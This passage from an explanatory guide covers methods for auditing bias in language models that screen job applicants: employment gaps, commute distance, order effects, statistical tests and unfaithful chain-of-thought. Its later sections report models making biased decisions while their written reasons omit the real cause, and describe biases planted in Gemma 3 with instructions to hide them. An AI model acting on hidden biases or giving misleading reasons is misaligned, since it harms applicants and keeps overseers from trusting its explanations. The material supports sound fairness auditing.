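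In the main results, the leave sentence had no significant effect on whether OpenAI's GPT-3.5 accepted suitable résumés, but the researchers did report a bias in how it handled résumés from other occupations. NYU Tandon School of Engineering's press release, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), described GPT-3.5 as consistently biased on parental gaps, though less often than Claude. The paper's main results do not support a claim that strong.

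The effect also varied between versions of the same product. With the first version of Claude, the differences were 5.8 points in information technology, 6.4 in teaching and 15.2 in construction. With Claude 2, they were 17.1, 13.5 and 6.0. An employer that had tested only the first version would have focused on construction, where the difference was smallest after the upgrade.

Some hiring systems summarise a résumé before judging it, so Veldanda and colleagues also asked each model to summarise the résumés, keeping the information most important for employment. Depending on the occupation and the name, GPT-3.5 mentioned the leave in 23% to 65% of its summaries, and Bard in 28% to 48% of those it produced. Bard often returned an error message instead. Claude mentioned the leave in 28% to 60% of its summaries for information technology and teaching.

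When the models judged these summaries instead of the full résumés, the leave no longer had a significant effect. Many summaries omitted the leave, but that can't fully explain the result, because the researchers found little evidence of bias even in summaries that mentioned it. They suggest that models can attend to relevant facts more easily in a shorter text. A researcher who finds no effect in a system that uses summaries should check that the summaries still mention the employment gap.

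### What the leave sentence combines

The added sentence introduced at least three differences: the applicant had been away from work for two years, had two young children and had chosen to put personal information on her résumé. Any of these could have lowered her chances.

Some evidence suggests that family status affected Claude even without an employment gap. In another version, the researchers added only "Please note that I am currently pregnant", which mentions no time out of work. This sentence changed Claude's acceptance rates more than the leave sentence did in all 24 job categories. Pregnancy suggests a future absence, so this version does not isolate the effect of parenthood, but the result makes it hard to attribute the leave sentence's effect to unemployment alone.

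The researchers used a method that elicits text that a small open model, Alpaca, is more likely to produce when the sentence is added. This text included objections that personal information about maternity leave was irrelevant to the job. A human recruiter might also object to the sentence for this reason, without objecting to parents or to gaps.

Four versions of the dispatcher's application would separate most of this. The invented average scores are:

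| | No mention of children | Mentions two children |
|---|---|---|
| In work now | 82 | 79 |
| Out of work for two years | 75 | 76 |

Adding a sentence like Veldanda's to the first version would lower the score from 82 to 76. In the table, two years out of work lowers the score by 7 points when the application does not mention children. Mentioning children lowers it by 3 points when she has a job but raises it by 1 when she has a gap, perhaps because they explain the gap. Calling the 6-point drop a penalty for unemployment would understate that penalty and miss the one for parenthood. To control for the oddness of the sentence, both columns need a personal line of similar length, such as one about two dogs in the column without children.

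The distinction can matter legally because an employment gap may reveal something the law protects. Veldanda and colleagues point to the US Pregnancy Discrimination Act, which forbids hiring discrimination against pregnant women. According to *BiasLab*, New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a published independent bias audit covering protected categories, including sex.

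An audit that only swaps men's and women's names would not detect a penalty for employment gaps, because both versions have the same work history. The penalty could still fall mainly on women. Kristal and colleagues report that over 70% of British women who had worked full-time take 6 to 18 months out of paid work after having a child. A company could find the problem by testing gaps directly or by comparing the scores of its real male and female applicants. Employers should also check whether the law where they hire prohibits discrimination based on unemployment, since a penalty could then be unlawful even if it fell equally on men and women.

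### Agreeing with a statement about gaps

Newer models, including all ten in *BiasLab*, give answers that seem favourable to applicants with employment gaps when asked about them directly. *BiasLab* presented the statement that such candidates perform as well on the job, and its opposite, 30 times each in twelve languages, for 720 answers per model. It scored the answers from −2 to +2, with positive scores favouring candidates with gaps. GPT-5.2 averaged 1.78, Gemini 3 Flash 1.54 and Claude Sonnet 4 0.99. DeepSeek V3.2 had the lowest average, 0.34.

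Two models gave inconsistent answers, which the averages don't show. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B slightly disagreed that candidates with gaps perform as well as other candidates, and disagreed more strongly that they do not. These statements are opposites, so at least one should be true. The models may tend to avoid agreeing with anything unfavourable about a group of people. Most of the models showed a similar pattern when asked to compare male and female managers. Their disagreement that men are better managers was stronger than their agreement that women are.

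Scoring an application differs from responding to the statement, which mentions the gap explicitly and elicits a general opinion. In a résumé, the gap appears only as a pair of dates among dozens of other facts. A model might give the approved answer when the topic is explicit and still lower the score of a résumé whose last job ended a year ago. A model that is sceptical about gaps might also leave a score unchanged because it failed to notice one.

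The statement also concerns job performance, which is only one factor in hiring. The American employers who preferred unemployed applicants to employed ones may have expected them to be easier to recruit, not to do better work. Similarly, a model could rate the dispatcher as likely to perform as well as anyone and still rank her lower, on the assumption that the employer would want an explanation for the gap.

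Ranking applicants also forces a choice that stating an opinion does not. Suppose the dispatcher and another applicant are equal in every other respect and only one interview is left. A model that gave employment gaps almost no weight could still use hers to break the tie every time. Its agreement that candidates with gaps perform about as well would be sincere, so far as that word applies to a model, yet it would reject all of them in close contests. An agreement score of 1.78 also can't be converted into points on a résumé or places in a ranking.

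*BiasLab* makes the same distinction, describing its results as responses to a proposition, not as behaviour in a hiring process. The researchers reasonably argue that these opinions still matter because recruiters ask models for advice. A recruiter who asks whether to worry about a year out of work will probably be told it is no cause for concern, but the same model might take off five points when it scores the application.

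Researchers could settle this directly by giving the same ten models both the two statements and several hundred pairs of résumés, one with a gap and one without. If GPT-5.2 had the smallest penalty and DeepSeek V3.2 the largest, with the others between them in roughly the same order as on the statements, the statements would be a quick way to predict which models penalise gaps. Researchers would still need the résumé pairs to measure the size of the penalty.

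## Measuring the effect on scores and rankings

A three-point penalty can keep an applicant from getting an interview at one company and have no effect at another, depending on how each company uses the scores and how close the applicants' scores are. A researcher therefore has to decide which output to measure, and then show that the effect is larger than the model's normal variation.

### Scores, choices and ranked lists

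The measure of an effect depends on the form of the model's output. If the model scores each résumé separately, the researcher subtracts the near version's score from the far version's in each pair and averages the differences. If the model chooses between two applicants, the researcher compares how often it picks the near one with the 50% expected if distance made no difference. If the model ranks a list, the researcher counts the places an applicant loses when the address changes from near to far, or calculates the share of shortlisted applicants who drop off the shortlist.

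Ul Haq and colleagues scored each CV separately and ranked the CVs by score. To test an edit, they rescored the one edited CV, kept the other applicants' scores fixed, and looked up its new place in the ranking. Other systems give the model several applications at once and ask for an order, so an applicant's competitors can affect how the model rates them.

Suppose the dispatcher scores 82 at 2 miles and 79 at 25 miles, and five other people have applied:

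| | Closely spaced pool | Widely spaced pool |
|---|---|---|
| Other applicants' scores | 83, 81, 81, 80, 78 | 91, 76, 70, 63, 55 |
| Her place with 82 points | 2nd | 2nd |
| Her place with 79 points | 5th | 2nd |

In the closely spaced pool, the penalty moves her down three places, and she loses an interview if the company sees only three people. Her rank doesn't change in the widely spaced pool, because nobody else scored between 79 and 82. In a large pool, the number of places lost is roughly the penalty times the number of applicants at each point of the scale. With 300 applicants, including six at each point around her score, a three-point penalty would move her down about 18 places. A change in rank therefore depends on the pool as well as the model, so researchers should report the change in score too.

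A fixed cut-off works similarly. If the company interviews everyone with at least 70 points, a three-point penalty flips the decision only for applicants whose near version scored at least 70 but less than 73. If 4% of applicants are in that range, 4% of pairs flip.

Points also mean different things in different models. Roy and colleagues looked for the score cut-off that best reproduced each model's own shortlisting decisions, and found 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. The first two models would usually accept a candidate they scored at 65, while the other two would usually reject one. Dividing each effect by the standard deviation of that model's scores makes comparisons between models somewhat fairer.

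### A large experiment on freelancers

In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*, Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) measured the effects of many attributes at once. The researchers work for Malt, a European marketplace where companies hire freelancers. They generated 10,800 profiles of software developers in France by combining different skills, years of experience, daily rates, platform records, working preferences, degrees and names. They also wrote 16 project briefs. Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, rated the probability of hiring each profile for each brief on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers ran each of the 172,800 combinations three times and averaged the scores.

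This extends the two-by-two design to about ten attributes. Because the attributes vary independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one with a regression, which here amounts to comparing averages. The scores centred on 6.5, with a standard deviation of 1.3. Some of the effects were:

| Difference from an ideal profile | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Less experience than the brief required | −2.25 |
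| No record on the platform | −1.2 |
| Only loosely related skills | −0.7 |
| One completed project with a good review | −0.56 |
| Prefers remote work, but the job is on site | −0.5 |
| Closely related skills | −0.3 |
| Prefers different weekly hours | −0.09 |

The effect of weekly hours was too small to distinguish from zero. The model's explanations described hours as negotiable but were much stricter about remote work.

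Hoffmann and colleagues did not vary where the freelancers lived, so the remote-work penalty is not an effect of commuting. A developer who lives across the street from the client may want to work from home, and one who lives 25 miles away may be happy to come in. Since the brief required attendance, the 0.5-point penalty measures the effect of wanting to work remotely when the client had ruled it out. The penalty for having no platform record is also not an effect of unemployment.

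A freelancer with no platform record has no completed projects or reviews on Malt. The profile still lists one, five or nine years of professional experience, and someone fully booked by private clients would look the same as someone who had not worked for a year. The 1.2-point difference is therefore closer to a penalty for missing references than for unemployment.

The wording of the question would matter in a test of distance too. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that asking for the probability of hiring may lead the model to take into account whether the freelancer would accept the project. A model could therefore give a distant dispatcher a lower score because it predicts she would turn the job down, even if it also predicts she would do it well. Asking for a suitability score instead would help show whether this was happening.

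Hoffmann and colleagues also had the model rank random groups of three profiles for the same brief. Skills that matched the brief became by far the most influential attribute, while experience and platform record lost much of their weight. Names, degrees and the prestige of former employers, which had hardly mattered when the model scored profiles separately, gained weight. The researchers suggest that these details help the model distinguish between similar candidates when ranking them. If so, a test that used only separate scores could miss a preference that would decide a close ranking.

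This evidence is preliminary. The weights are shares of a total, so an attribute's weight can rise just because the others fall. An effect of 2 is a 2% share when the effects total 100, but a 4% share if the other effects shrink until the total is 50. Also, the prompt printed in the paper for the ranking test is a copy of the scoring prompt, an instruction to score one freelancer, so it is unclear exactly what the model had to do.

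### Order effects

Showing a model two résumés together introduces an order effect. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models pairs of résumés for 70 professions and asked which candidate was more suitable. One résumé in each pair had a man's name and the other a woman's, and he showed every pair twice, swapping the names the second time. The models chose the candidate listed first 63.5% of the time. Twenty-one models significantly favoured the first candidate, and one favoured the second.

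A researcher could easily mistake a position effect of this size for an effect of distance. If the near version were always listed first, a model that ignored distance would still choose it 63.5% of the time and the far version 36.5% of the time, an apparent advantage of 27 percentage points.

The direction of the order effect varies between models, so a researcher can't reuse a correction from another study. Roy and colleagues tested four newer open models on résumés for 14 Indian job roles. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. The increase was 58% for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 45% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and both models chose the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. When the models compared four résumés, the strongest did best when it came last.

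Labels can affect the choice too. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B", the models chose Candidate A 52.3% of the time, so labels need to alternate along with positions.

The usual solution is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose a model compares the near and far versions of 1,000 dispatcher résumés, with these invented results:

| Choice when near version is first | Choice when far version is first | Pairs |
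|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | 160 |
| Far | Far | 100 |
| Near | Far | 640 |
| Far | Near | 100 |

A researcher who used only the first order would find that the model chose the near version 80% of the time, and one who used only the other order would find 26%. The average, 53%, is a fair estimate of the preference for nearby applicants, but it doesn't show that position decided 740 of the 1,000 pairs. Distance made a consistent difference in at most 260 pairs, with the model choosing the near version in 160 and the far version in 100.

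Showing each pair once, with each order used for half of the pairs, takes fewer calls. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) used this method. It also cancels the order effect on average, but does not show which choices depended on position. For longer lists, trying every order soon becomes impractical. Four résumés have 24 possible orders, all of which Roy and colleagues tested, but ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating a list of four (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) puts each résumé in each position once with four calls.

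Allowing ties gives the model an alternative to choosing by the order of the résumés. When Chen and Xiao forced models to choose, the models seemed to select applicants with hints of a minority background at 0.39 times the rate of applicants with Anglo hints, which would look like severe discrimination. The disparity disappeared when the models could declare a tie.

But a tie does not prove that the attribute has no effect. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five recent models rank groups of four applications for jobs, loans or medical treatment, with ties allowed. The models tied all four every time when the applications differed only in names suggesting different races, and also when they differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. A model may tie four nearly identical applications because that is the obvious answer. Distance could still influence its choice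 if it had to pick between two dispatchers with different careers.

Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also used groups of applicants with different qualifications. They balanced the groups so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each list position. The models never tied these applicants, and Vohra and Ravikiran could estimate the effect of race across many groups. They found no clear effect of race, but being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 places. The same design would work for distance, with near and far applicants instead of racial groups.

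Showing a model two identical résumés is also a poor test for order effects. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), the judge models rated identical texts as ties in both orders, but order affected their choices when only one text displayed citations. Researchers should test for order effects using pairs like those in the actual experiment.

Scoring each résumé separately avoids the problem because the prompt contains no other résumé, but it can produce a different result. Rozado found that the models chose the woman 56.9% of the time when comparing two CVs. When they rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's average advantage was only 0.09 standard deviations, and no model showed a significant difference on its own. An employer should test the format its system uses, because a model that shows no significant preference in separate scores may still show one in comparisons.

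### Null pairs

The seven runs that Ul Haq and colleagues made of each unchanged CV contain 21 null pairs per CV. The CVs competed in pools of 41 to 65, and their ranks and places on the shortlist varied considerably:

| | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Average standard deviation of a CV's rank | 4.46 places | 1.95 places |
| Accept-or-reject decisions that differed from the CV's usual one | 5.6% | 1.7% |
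| Members of the usual top five missing from a single run's top five | 29.6% | 18.3% |

A typical run of Luna thus replaced about one and a half of the usual five shortlisted candidates. Ties at the cut-off caused part of this, because the rubric's scores are fairly coarse. Scores can be much steadier with other models and settings. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, where the settings minimised randomness, only 2.48% of the freelancer scores changed between runs.

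Ul Haq and colleagues found that when they reran Luna on unchanged CVs, it dropped 29.6% of the applicants it had originally shortlisted. It dropped 38.9% when they added a line to each CV giving the applicant's ethnicity as White, and 50.0% when the line gave it as Asian. The average scores for these groups did not differ significantly. Without the baseline from the unchanged CVs, they could have concluded from the 50.0% figure that Luna was strongly biased against Asian applicants.

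The researchers measured the effect of an edit by rescoring one CV and keeping the other scores fixed, but they measured the baseline of ordinary variation by rescoring the whole pool, which gives the shortlist more chances to change. This may be why most edits seemed to change Sol's shortlist less than rerunning it did, with exclusion rates of 3.7% to 14.8% compared with a baseline of 18.3%. A better baseline would rescore one unchanged CV at a time and keep the other scores fixed, as in the test of an edit.

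Null pairs also guard against regression to the mean. Applicants who reach the top five in a single run get there partly by luck, so their scores will tend to drop in the next run even if nothing changes. A researcher who took the five best nearby dispatchers, changed their home addresses to ones 25 miles away and rescored them would probably see their scores drop even if the model ignored distance. Rescoring the same five without the edit would show how large a drop to expect from luck alone.

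Null pairs do not detect sensitivity to irrelevant changes in the text. Ul Haq and colleagues also tested Laya, a small model that returns probabilities for fixed answers instead of writing text. Its output was identical in every run, but adding just a name or almost any line about gender, ethnicity or origin moved the average CV down by up to two places, and 11.8% to 23.5% of shortlisted applicants lost their place. This also happened to the reference groups, such as men and White applicants. For the dispatcher, a useful extra check would be to change "2 miles" to "2.0 miles". If that lowered the score by as much as "25 miles" did, the model would be reacting to the edit and not to the distance.

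Large run-to-run variation can also hide a real effect. Stating that an applicant was female raised scores by 0.12 points with JEV, another model that returns probabilities, and by 0.33 points with Luna. Only JEV's smaller effect was statistically significant, because its scores hardly varied between runs. Luna's true effect could therefore be zero, or it could be larger than JEV's.

### Testing whether an effect is more than noise

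For separate scores, the basic calculation is short. If *d*ᵢ is the far version's score minus the near version's for base résumé *i*, the effect is the mean paired difference

*d̄* = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ) / *n*,

and its standard error is the standard deviation of the differences divided by √*n*. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors on either side of the mean. Taking differences within pairs removes everything the two versions share, such as the quality of the applicant's experience, which would otherwise account for most of the variation.

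Repeating the same pair reduces the noise, but adding new base résumés usually helps more. Suppose a single score has a standard deviation of 4.11 between runs, as with Luna, and the true effect of distance varies between résumés with a standard deviation of 4. With *n* base résumés and *m* runs of each version, the standard error is

√[(4² + 2 × 4.11² / *m*) / *n*].

Running 200 pairs five times each gives a standard error of 0.34 points. Running 1,000 different pairs once each takes the same number of calls but lowers the standard error to 0.22, because repeating a pair doesn't reduce the error that comes from differences between résumés.

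For yes-or-no decisions, the standard method is McNemar's test. Suppose a model judges 1,000 pairs, each made from a different base résumé:

| | Far version accepted | Far version rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Near version accepted | 560 | 70 |
| Near version rejected | 40 | 330 |

The model accepts 630 near versions and 600 far ones, so living far away lowers the acceptance rate by 3 percentage points. The 890 pairs with the same decision for both versions contain no evidence about the direction of the effect. McNemar's test uses only the flips. If *b* is the number in one direction and *c* the number in the other, then

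χ² = (*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (70 − 40)² / (70 + 40) = 900 / 110 ≈ 8.2.

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.004, meaning that if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur in about four of every thousand experiments. The 95% confidence interval for the effect is about 1 to 5 points. A test that treated the near and far résumés as unrelated groups would give a p-value of about 0.17, and the researcher might wrongly dismiss the effect.

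The 70–40 split in the direction of the flips suggests an effect of distance, because random flips should go equally often in each direction. The total number of flips is not evidence of an effect by itself. The variation that Ul Haq and colleagues measured implies that Luna would flip on roughly 7% to 11% of null pairs, so 110 flips in 1,000 pairs would be nearly normal for that model.

With few flips, the choice of formula can change the conclusion. If 9 flips favour the near version and 2 favour the far one, the formula above gives a p-value of 0.035. The "exact" version, which adds up the probabilities of all splits at least as uneven, gives 0.065. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend against the exact version because it is too cautious. They favour either the simple formula or a "mid-p" version, which counts only half the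 probability of the observed split and gives 0.039 here. Researchers should choose the version before seeing the results.

Both calculations assume that the pairs are independent. If the 1,000 pairs came from only 100 base résumés, each submitted for ten jobs, the ten results for one résumé would probably be similar. Statisticians measure this similarity with a correlation, *ρ*. With *m* pairs per base résumé, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of about

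1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*.

If *ρ* is 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 pairs provide about as much information as 270 independent ones. χ² falls from 8.2 to about 2.2 and the p-value rises to about 0.14, so the result is too weak to count as evidence of an effect.

The solution is to cluster by base résumé, treating all the pairs made from one résumé as a single unit. The simplest way is to average the ten differences for each résumé and analyse the 100 averages. Ul Haq and colleagues used another method, the bootstrap. They drew 2,000 random samples of whole CVs, recalculated the effect for each sample and used the spread of the results to measure uncertainty.

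Clustering standard errors works badly with few clusters. Hoffmann and colleagues clustered their 172,800 scores by project brief, but there were only 16 briefs, so their standard errors may be too small. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), whose experiment compared models before and after the later stage of training, did not cluster by model because 20 models were too few. Instead, they estimated the effect separately for each model and combined the estimates using a method that allows for differences between models.

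Testing many attributes also makes false positives more likely. If a researcher tests 20 attributes that have no effect, each at the 5% level, one will appear significant on average, and the chance of at least one false positive is about 64% if the tests are independent. The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 20 attributes the threshold becomes 0.0025, so the distance effect, with its p-value of 0.004, would no longer be significant.

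Ul Haq and colleagues, Rozado, and Vohra and Ravikiran all used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported effects. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than its position times 0.05 / *m*, and reports it along with all the smaller ones. For five attributes, the results might be:

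| Attribute | p-value | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|
| Home distance | 0.004 | 0.01 |
| Employment status | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| Access to a car | 0.028 | 0.03 |
| Spanish | 0.060 | 0.04 |
| Hobby | 0.400 | 0.05 |

The first three effects pass. Under the Bonferroni correction, which sets a limit of 0.01 for every attribute, only distance would pass. The number of attributes used in the correction must include every one the researcher tested, not just those that looked interesting afterwards. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed 36 comparisons in advance, and none passed. A program that checks its results repeatedly and stops early needs a further correction.

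### Stating an effect in units of a qualification

A 3-point lower acceptance rate or a change of 0.1 in a regression coefficient is hard for most employers to interpret. Bertrand and Mullainathan made their result easier to understand by comparing the effect of a White name with that of additional years of experience. Wang, Shen and Thaler did the same for language models, using years of education.

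They gave 29 models pairs of invented applicants for 177 occupations, with 70,800 pairs per model. The two applicants in each pair had different qualifications, and each résumé stated the applicant's gender, race and disability status. The model had to choose one. Because the applicants differed in several ways at once, the researchers could estimate how much each difference counted by fitting the equation

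log(odds of choosing applicant 1) = *β* × (difference in group) + *γ* × (difference in years of education) + …,

with further terms for work experience, grades, skills and position in the prompt. The effect of belonging to a group, in years of education, is then *β* / *γ*.

For the 20 models that had completed the later training, *β* for women was 0.1186 and *γ* was 0.1220, so being female was worth 0.1186 / 0.1220 = 0.97 years of education. When a man and a woman had equal qualifications, the models would choose the woman about 53% of the time. The same coefficients also allow a conversion into work experience, which had a coefficient of 0.5223 per year:

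| | Months of education | Months of work experience |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +11.7 | +2.7 |
| Black | +7.8 | +1.8 |
| Disabled | −6.5 | −1.5 |

Being female had the same effect as a year of education, or as less than three months of work, because the models gave a year of work more than four times as much weight as a year of education. The effect sounds large in years of education but modest in months of work, so researchers should report more than one conversion or explain why they chose a particular qualification.

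The conversion also assumes that each year of experience raises the score by the same amount. If a dispatcher's first two years raise her score by ten points and the next two by one, no single number of years can express a three-point penalty for distance. The researcher could instead add experience to the far version until its average score matched the near version's, and report the number of years added.

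A researcher has to vary a qualification in the same experiment, with the same model and prompt, to state the effect of distance in this way. The heating company lists some Spanish as desirable, so half the dispatchers could have it. If Spanish raised the score by six points and living 25 miles away lowered it by three, the effect of distance would be half the size of the effect of Spanish. Spanish would also be a better unit than experience for the effect of unemployment, because changing a job's end date can change an applicant's experience as well.

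## Whether the model's stated reasons reveal the effect

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Reading it takes a minute, far less time than testing the hundreds of résumé pairs needed to measure an effect. But it can't reliably replace the experiment, because models have left out facts that changed their decisions and cited as reasons facts that didn't. If a model rejected the dispatcher and wrote that 25 miles was too far for a 7 a.m. start, an employer would still need the experiment to check whether the distance changed the decision.

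### Defining an unverbalized bias

Arcuschin and colleagues call an attribute an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. The flips must lean in one direction by more than chance would explain, which they check with McNemar's test. The model must also cite the attribute as a reason in no more than 30% of the flips:

flips in which either explanation cites the attribute ÷ all flips ≤ 0.3.

When changing a fact flips the decision, there are two explanations to check, one for the accepted version of the résumé and one for the rejected version. The model counts as having verbalized the fact if either explanation cites it. Repeating the fact while summarising the résumé doesn't count, but dismissing it does, so a model that wrote that the commute was "not a factor" would have verbalized it.

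An attribute can therefore count as unverbalized even if the model sometimes cites it. The paper includes an example of QwQ-32B's preference for Spanish speakers in which the model lists bilingualism among the accepted applicant's strengths. The preference still counts because the model cited Spanish in only 11.8% of the flips.

### A program that proposes its own attributes

In most experiments, the researcher decides which attributes to test. Arcuschin and colleagues built a program that looks for them:

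1. The program sorts the résumés into ten groups of similar ones and takes three from each. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 résumés and proposes attributes that might influence a decision, without seeing the tested model's answers.
2. GPT-4.1-mini writes two versions of each résumé, one that strengthens the attribute and one that weakens or removes it.
3. GPT-5.2 acts as a judge and rates up to 100 pairs per attribute, from 1 to 5, on how well they isolate it. The program keeps the attribute if at least 75% of the pairs score 4 or 5.
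4. The program checks 200 of the tested model's explanations for unedited résumés, and drops any attribute that the model cites in more than 30% of them.
5. The tested model judges both versions of 200 résumés, then of larger and larger samples. At each stage, GPT-5-mini reads the explanations for the flips, and the program drops attributes that the model cites in more than 30% of them. Testing stops early if the evidence for an effect is already strong, or if a significant result has become very unlikely.

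The judge removed 235 of 556 attributes (42%) across hiring, loan approval and university admissions. In hiring alone, it removed 167 of 257 (65%). Some pairs meant to vary school prestige also changed the type of degree, replacing a Harvard bachelor's with a two-year community college degree. Pairs meant to vary age also added or removed years of work, and the judge accepted none of them. Willingness to relocate can be stated in one sentence, and all the pairs that varied it passed.

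Stopping early needs a stricter threshold because each extra look at the data is another opportunity for a false positive. If the final test requires a result *z* standard errors from zero, and the program has used a fraction *t* of the résumés, the early result must exceed

*z* / √*t*.

For an ordinary 5% test, *z* is 1.96. The result would have to exceed 3.92 after a quarter of the résumés (a p-value of about 0.0001) and 2.77 halfway through (about 0.006). The program also applies a Bonferroni correction for the number of attributes. Arcuschin and colleagues estimate that early stopping cut the total cost by about a third, to roughly $5,000 for all three tasks.

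### Effects the models left out

The researchers tested seven models released in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The hiring task used 1,336 résumés and a mid-level information technology job at Meta. Every model had at least one unverbalized bias, and most effects were between 3 and 5 percentage points. Five models favoured women, and five favoured applicants whose names or affiliations suggested they were Black.

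An explanation can look reasonable on its own and give no sign that race affected the decision. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two versions of an application from a janitor who earned $156,564 a year. When the application described him as Caucasian, the model called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

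The program's final list doesn't include everything that affects a model. Of the 90 attributes that reached Claude Sonnet 4 in the hiring task, the program dropped 65 because the model cited them too often and 19 because they showed no clear effect, which left 6. The researchers calculate that an effect usually has to be about 4 to 5 points for the program to have an 80% chance of detecting it, so the program could easily miss a 3-point penalty for distance.

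A third of the 52 effects reported across the three tasks have 95% confidence intervals that include zero. But the researchers calculated the intervals with a formula for two unrelated groups, which makes paired results look less certain than they are.

To check the program, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B for the loan task. They chose 20 attributes and tested each in both directions, sometimes instructing the model to hide the bias and sometimes to state it openly. The program correctly filtered out all 40 open biases and found 34 of the 40 secret ones. It missed the other six because GPT-5-mini mistook related words in the explanations for citations. In a separate check on 100 explanations, GPT-5-mini agreed with human readers 84% of the time.

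However, the planted biases were much stronger than the natural ones. The secret instructions told the model to always approve one kind of applicant and always reject the other. The program's 85% detection rate for these biases is therefore weak evidence of how often it would find a bias of three points.

### Location and employment gaps

The models cited candidate location in every flipped decision examined, so it was not an unverbalized bias. But those decisions involved addresses abroad, not long commutes. A model could cite a foreign address every time and still omit from its stated reasons a 25-mile commute that lowered the dispatcher's score by three points.

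An attribute's absence from the list of unverbalized biases is weak evidence that it has no effect. Willingness to relocate was not on the list, but when the researchers generated the edits three times for Gemma 3 12B, stating that willingness raised the acceptance rate by 3.1, 3.0 and 2.2 points. Presenting the applicant as a woman, which the program had reported as a bias in two other models, raised the rate by only 2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points.

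The paper and its appendices report no result for employment gaps. The closest attribute in the hiring task was years of industry experience, which the edits changed from 4 to 10. The tested model cited experience in 33% of its explanations for unedited résumés. This was just above the cut-off, so the program dropped the attribute before testing any pairs.

An employment gap might not have reached even that stage, because moving the dates of a job usually changes the applicant's experience too, and the judge rejected the age edits over a similar problem. A researcher could avoid this by supplying the attribute, which the program allows, and writing the edits by hand so that experience stays constant.

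### Realistic company details

Arcuschin and colleagues took their hiring data from an earlier experiment, in which the effects that models didn't mention were larger. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models information technology résumés that differed only in names and pronouns, and told the models not to discriminate. With a simple prompt, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. The researchers then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page to the prompt.

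When given Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black applicants 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White applicants. The gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 points to 11. Across all settings, gaps by race or gender reached 12 points, always in favour of Black or female applicants. Removing the language about diversity from Meta's page left gaps of similar size.

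The models gave these yes-or-no answers without explanations. When Karvonen and Marks asked the models to reason first, the gap disappeared in the prompts with Meta's details. It returned when they told the models to accept only applicants in roughly the top 10%. Asking for reasons can therefore change the decision, so an auditor who adds "explain your reasoning" to a system that returns only yes or no is not testing the system the employer uses.

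Where the gaps persisted, Karvonen and Marks used keywords and GPT-4o to search the explanations for references to race or gender, and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a setting where it favoured Black and female applicants by 10 to 11 points. Its decision flipped for 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of those cases.

The model's explanation for one of these flips could mislead someone interested in distance. The model accepted a résumé under the name Tamika Williams and rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker. One concern it listed about Baker was that he had not specified his location, which could be a problem for the required offices. It did not list this concern for Williams, who hadn't specified a location either. A recruiter who read only the rejection might conclude that Baker should have given his address, but neither version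 included one, so its absence can't explain the different decisions.

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the effect inside the model. As a model reads text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers found the direction in which the average activations for Black and White people differed, and moved each résumé's activations to the midpoint along that direction:

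new activations = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*,

where *v* is the original activations, *u* is the direction (with length 1) and *b* is the midpoint. They did the same for gender. In the four open models they tested, this reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 points, usually less than 1. This is good evidence that the models' internal representations of race and gender helped produce the gaps. A researcher could look for a similar direction for near and distant applicants, but only in a model whose internal workings are accessible.

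### What silence proves

An explanation can leave out a reason without being false. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that an explanation compresses a complicated computation and is bound to omit some of it. They gave small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. In at least 80% of the cases where a model switched to the hinted answer, its explanation didn't mention the hint.

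The researchers then generated many explanations for each question. With the professor hint, Gemma 3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the hint at least once in 16 attempts. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly raised the chance for less natural hints, such as black squares marking the answer. The researchers also found that a hint could affect the answer through the written reasoning even when the model never mentioned it. A screening model might similarly write that the dispatcher could struggle with early shifts, without mentioning the 25-mile distance that prompted the concern.

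This is a good reason not to call every omission deception, but it is little help to an employer who reads one explanation per applicant. If every attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a 90% chance of at least one mention in 16 attempts would require only about a 13% chance per attempt.

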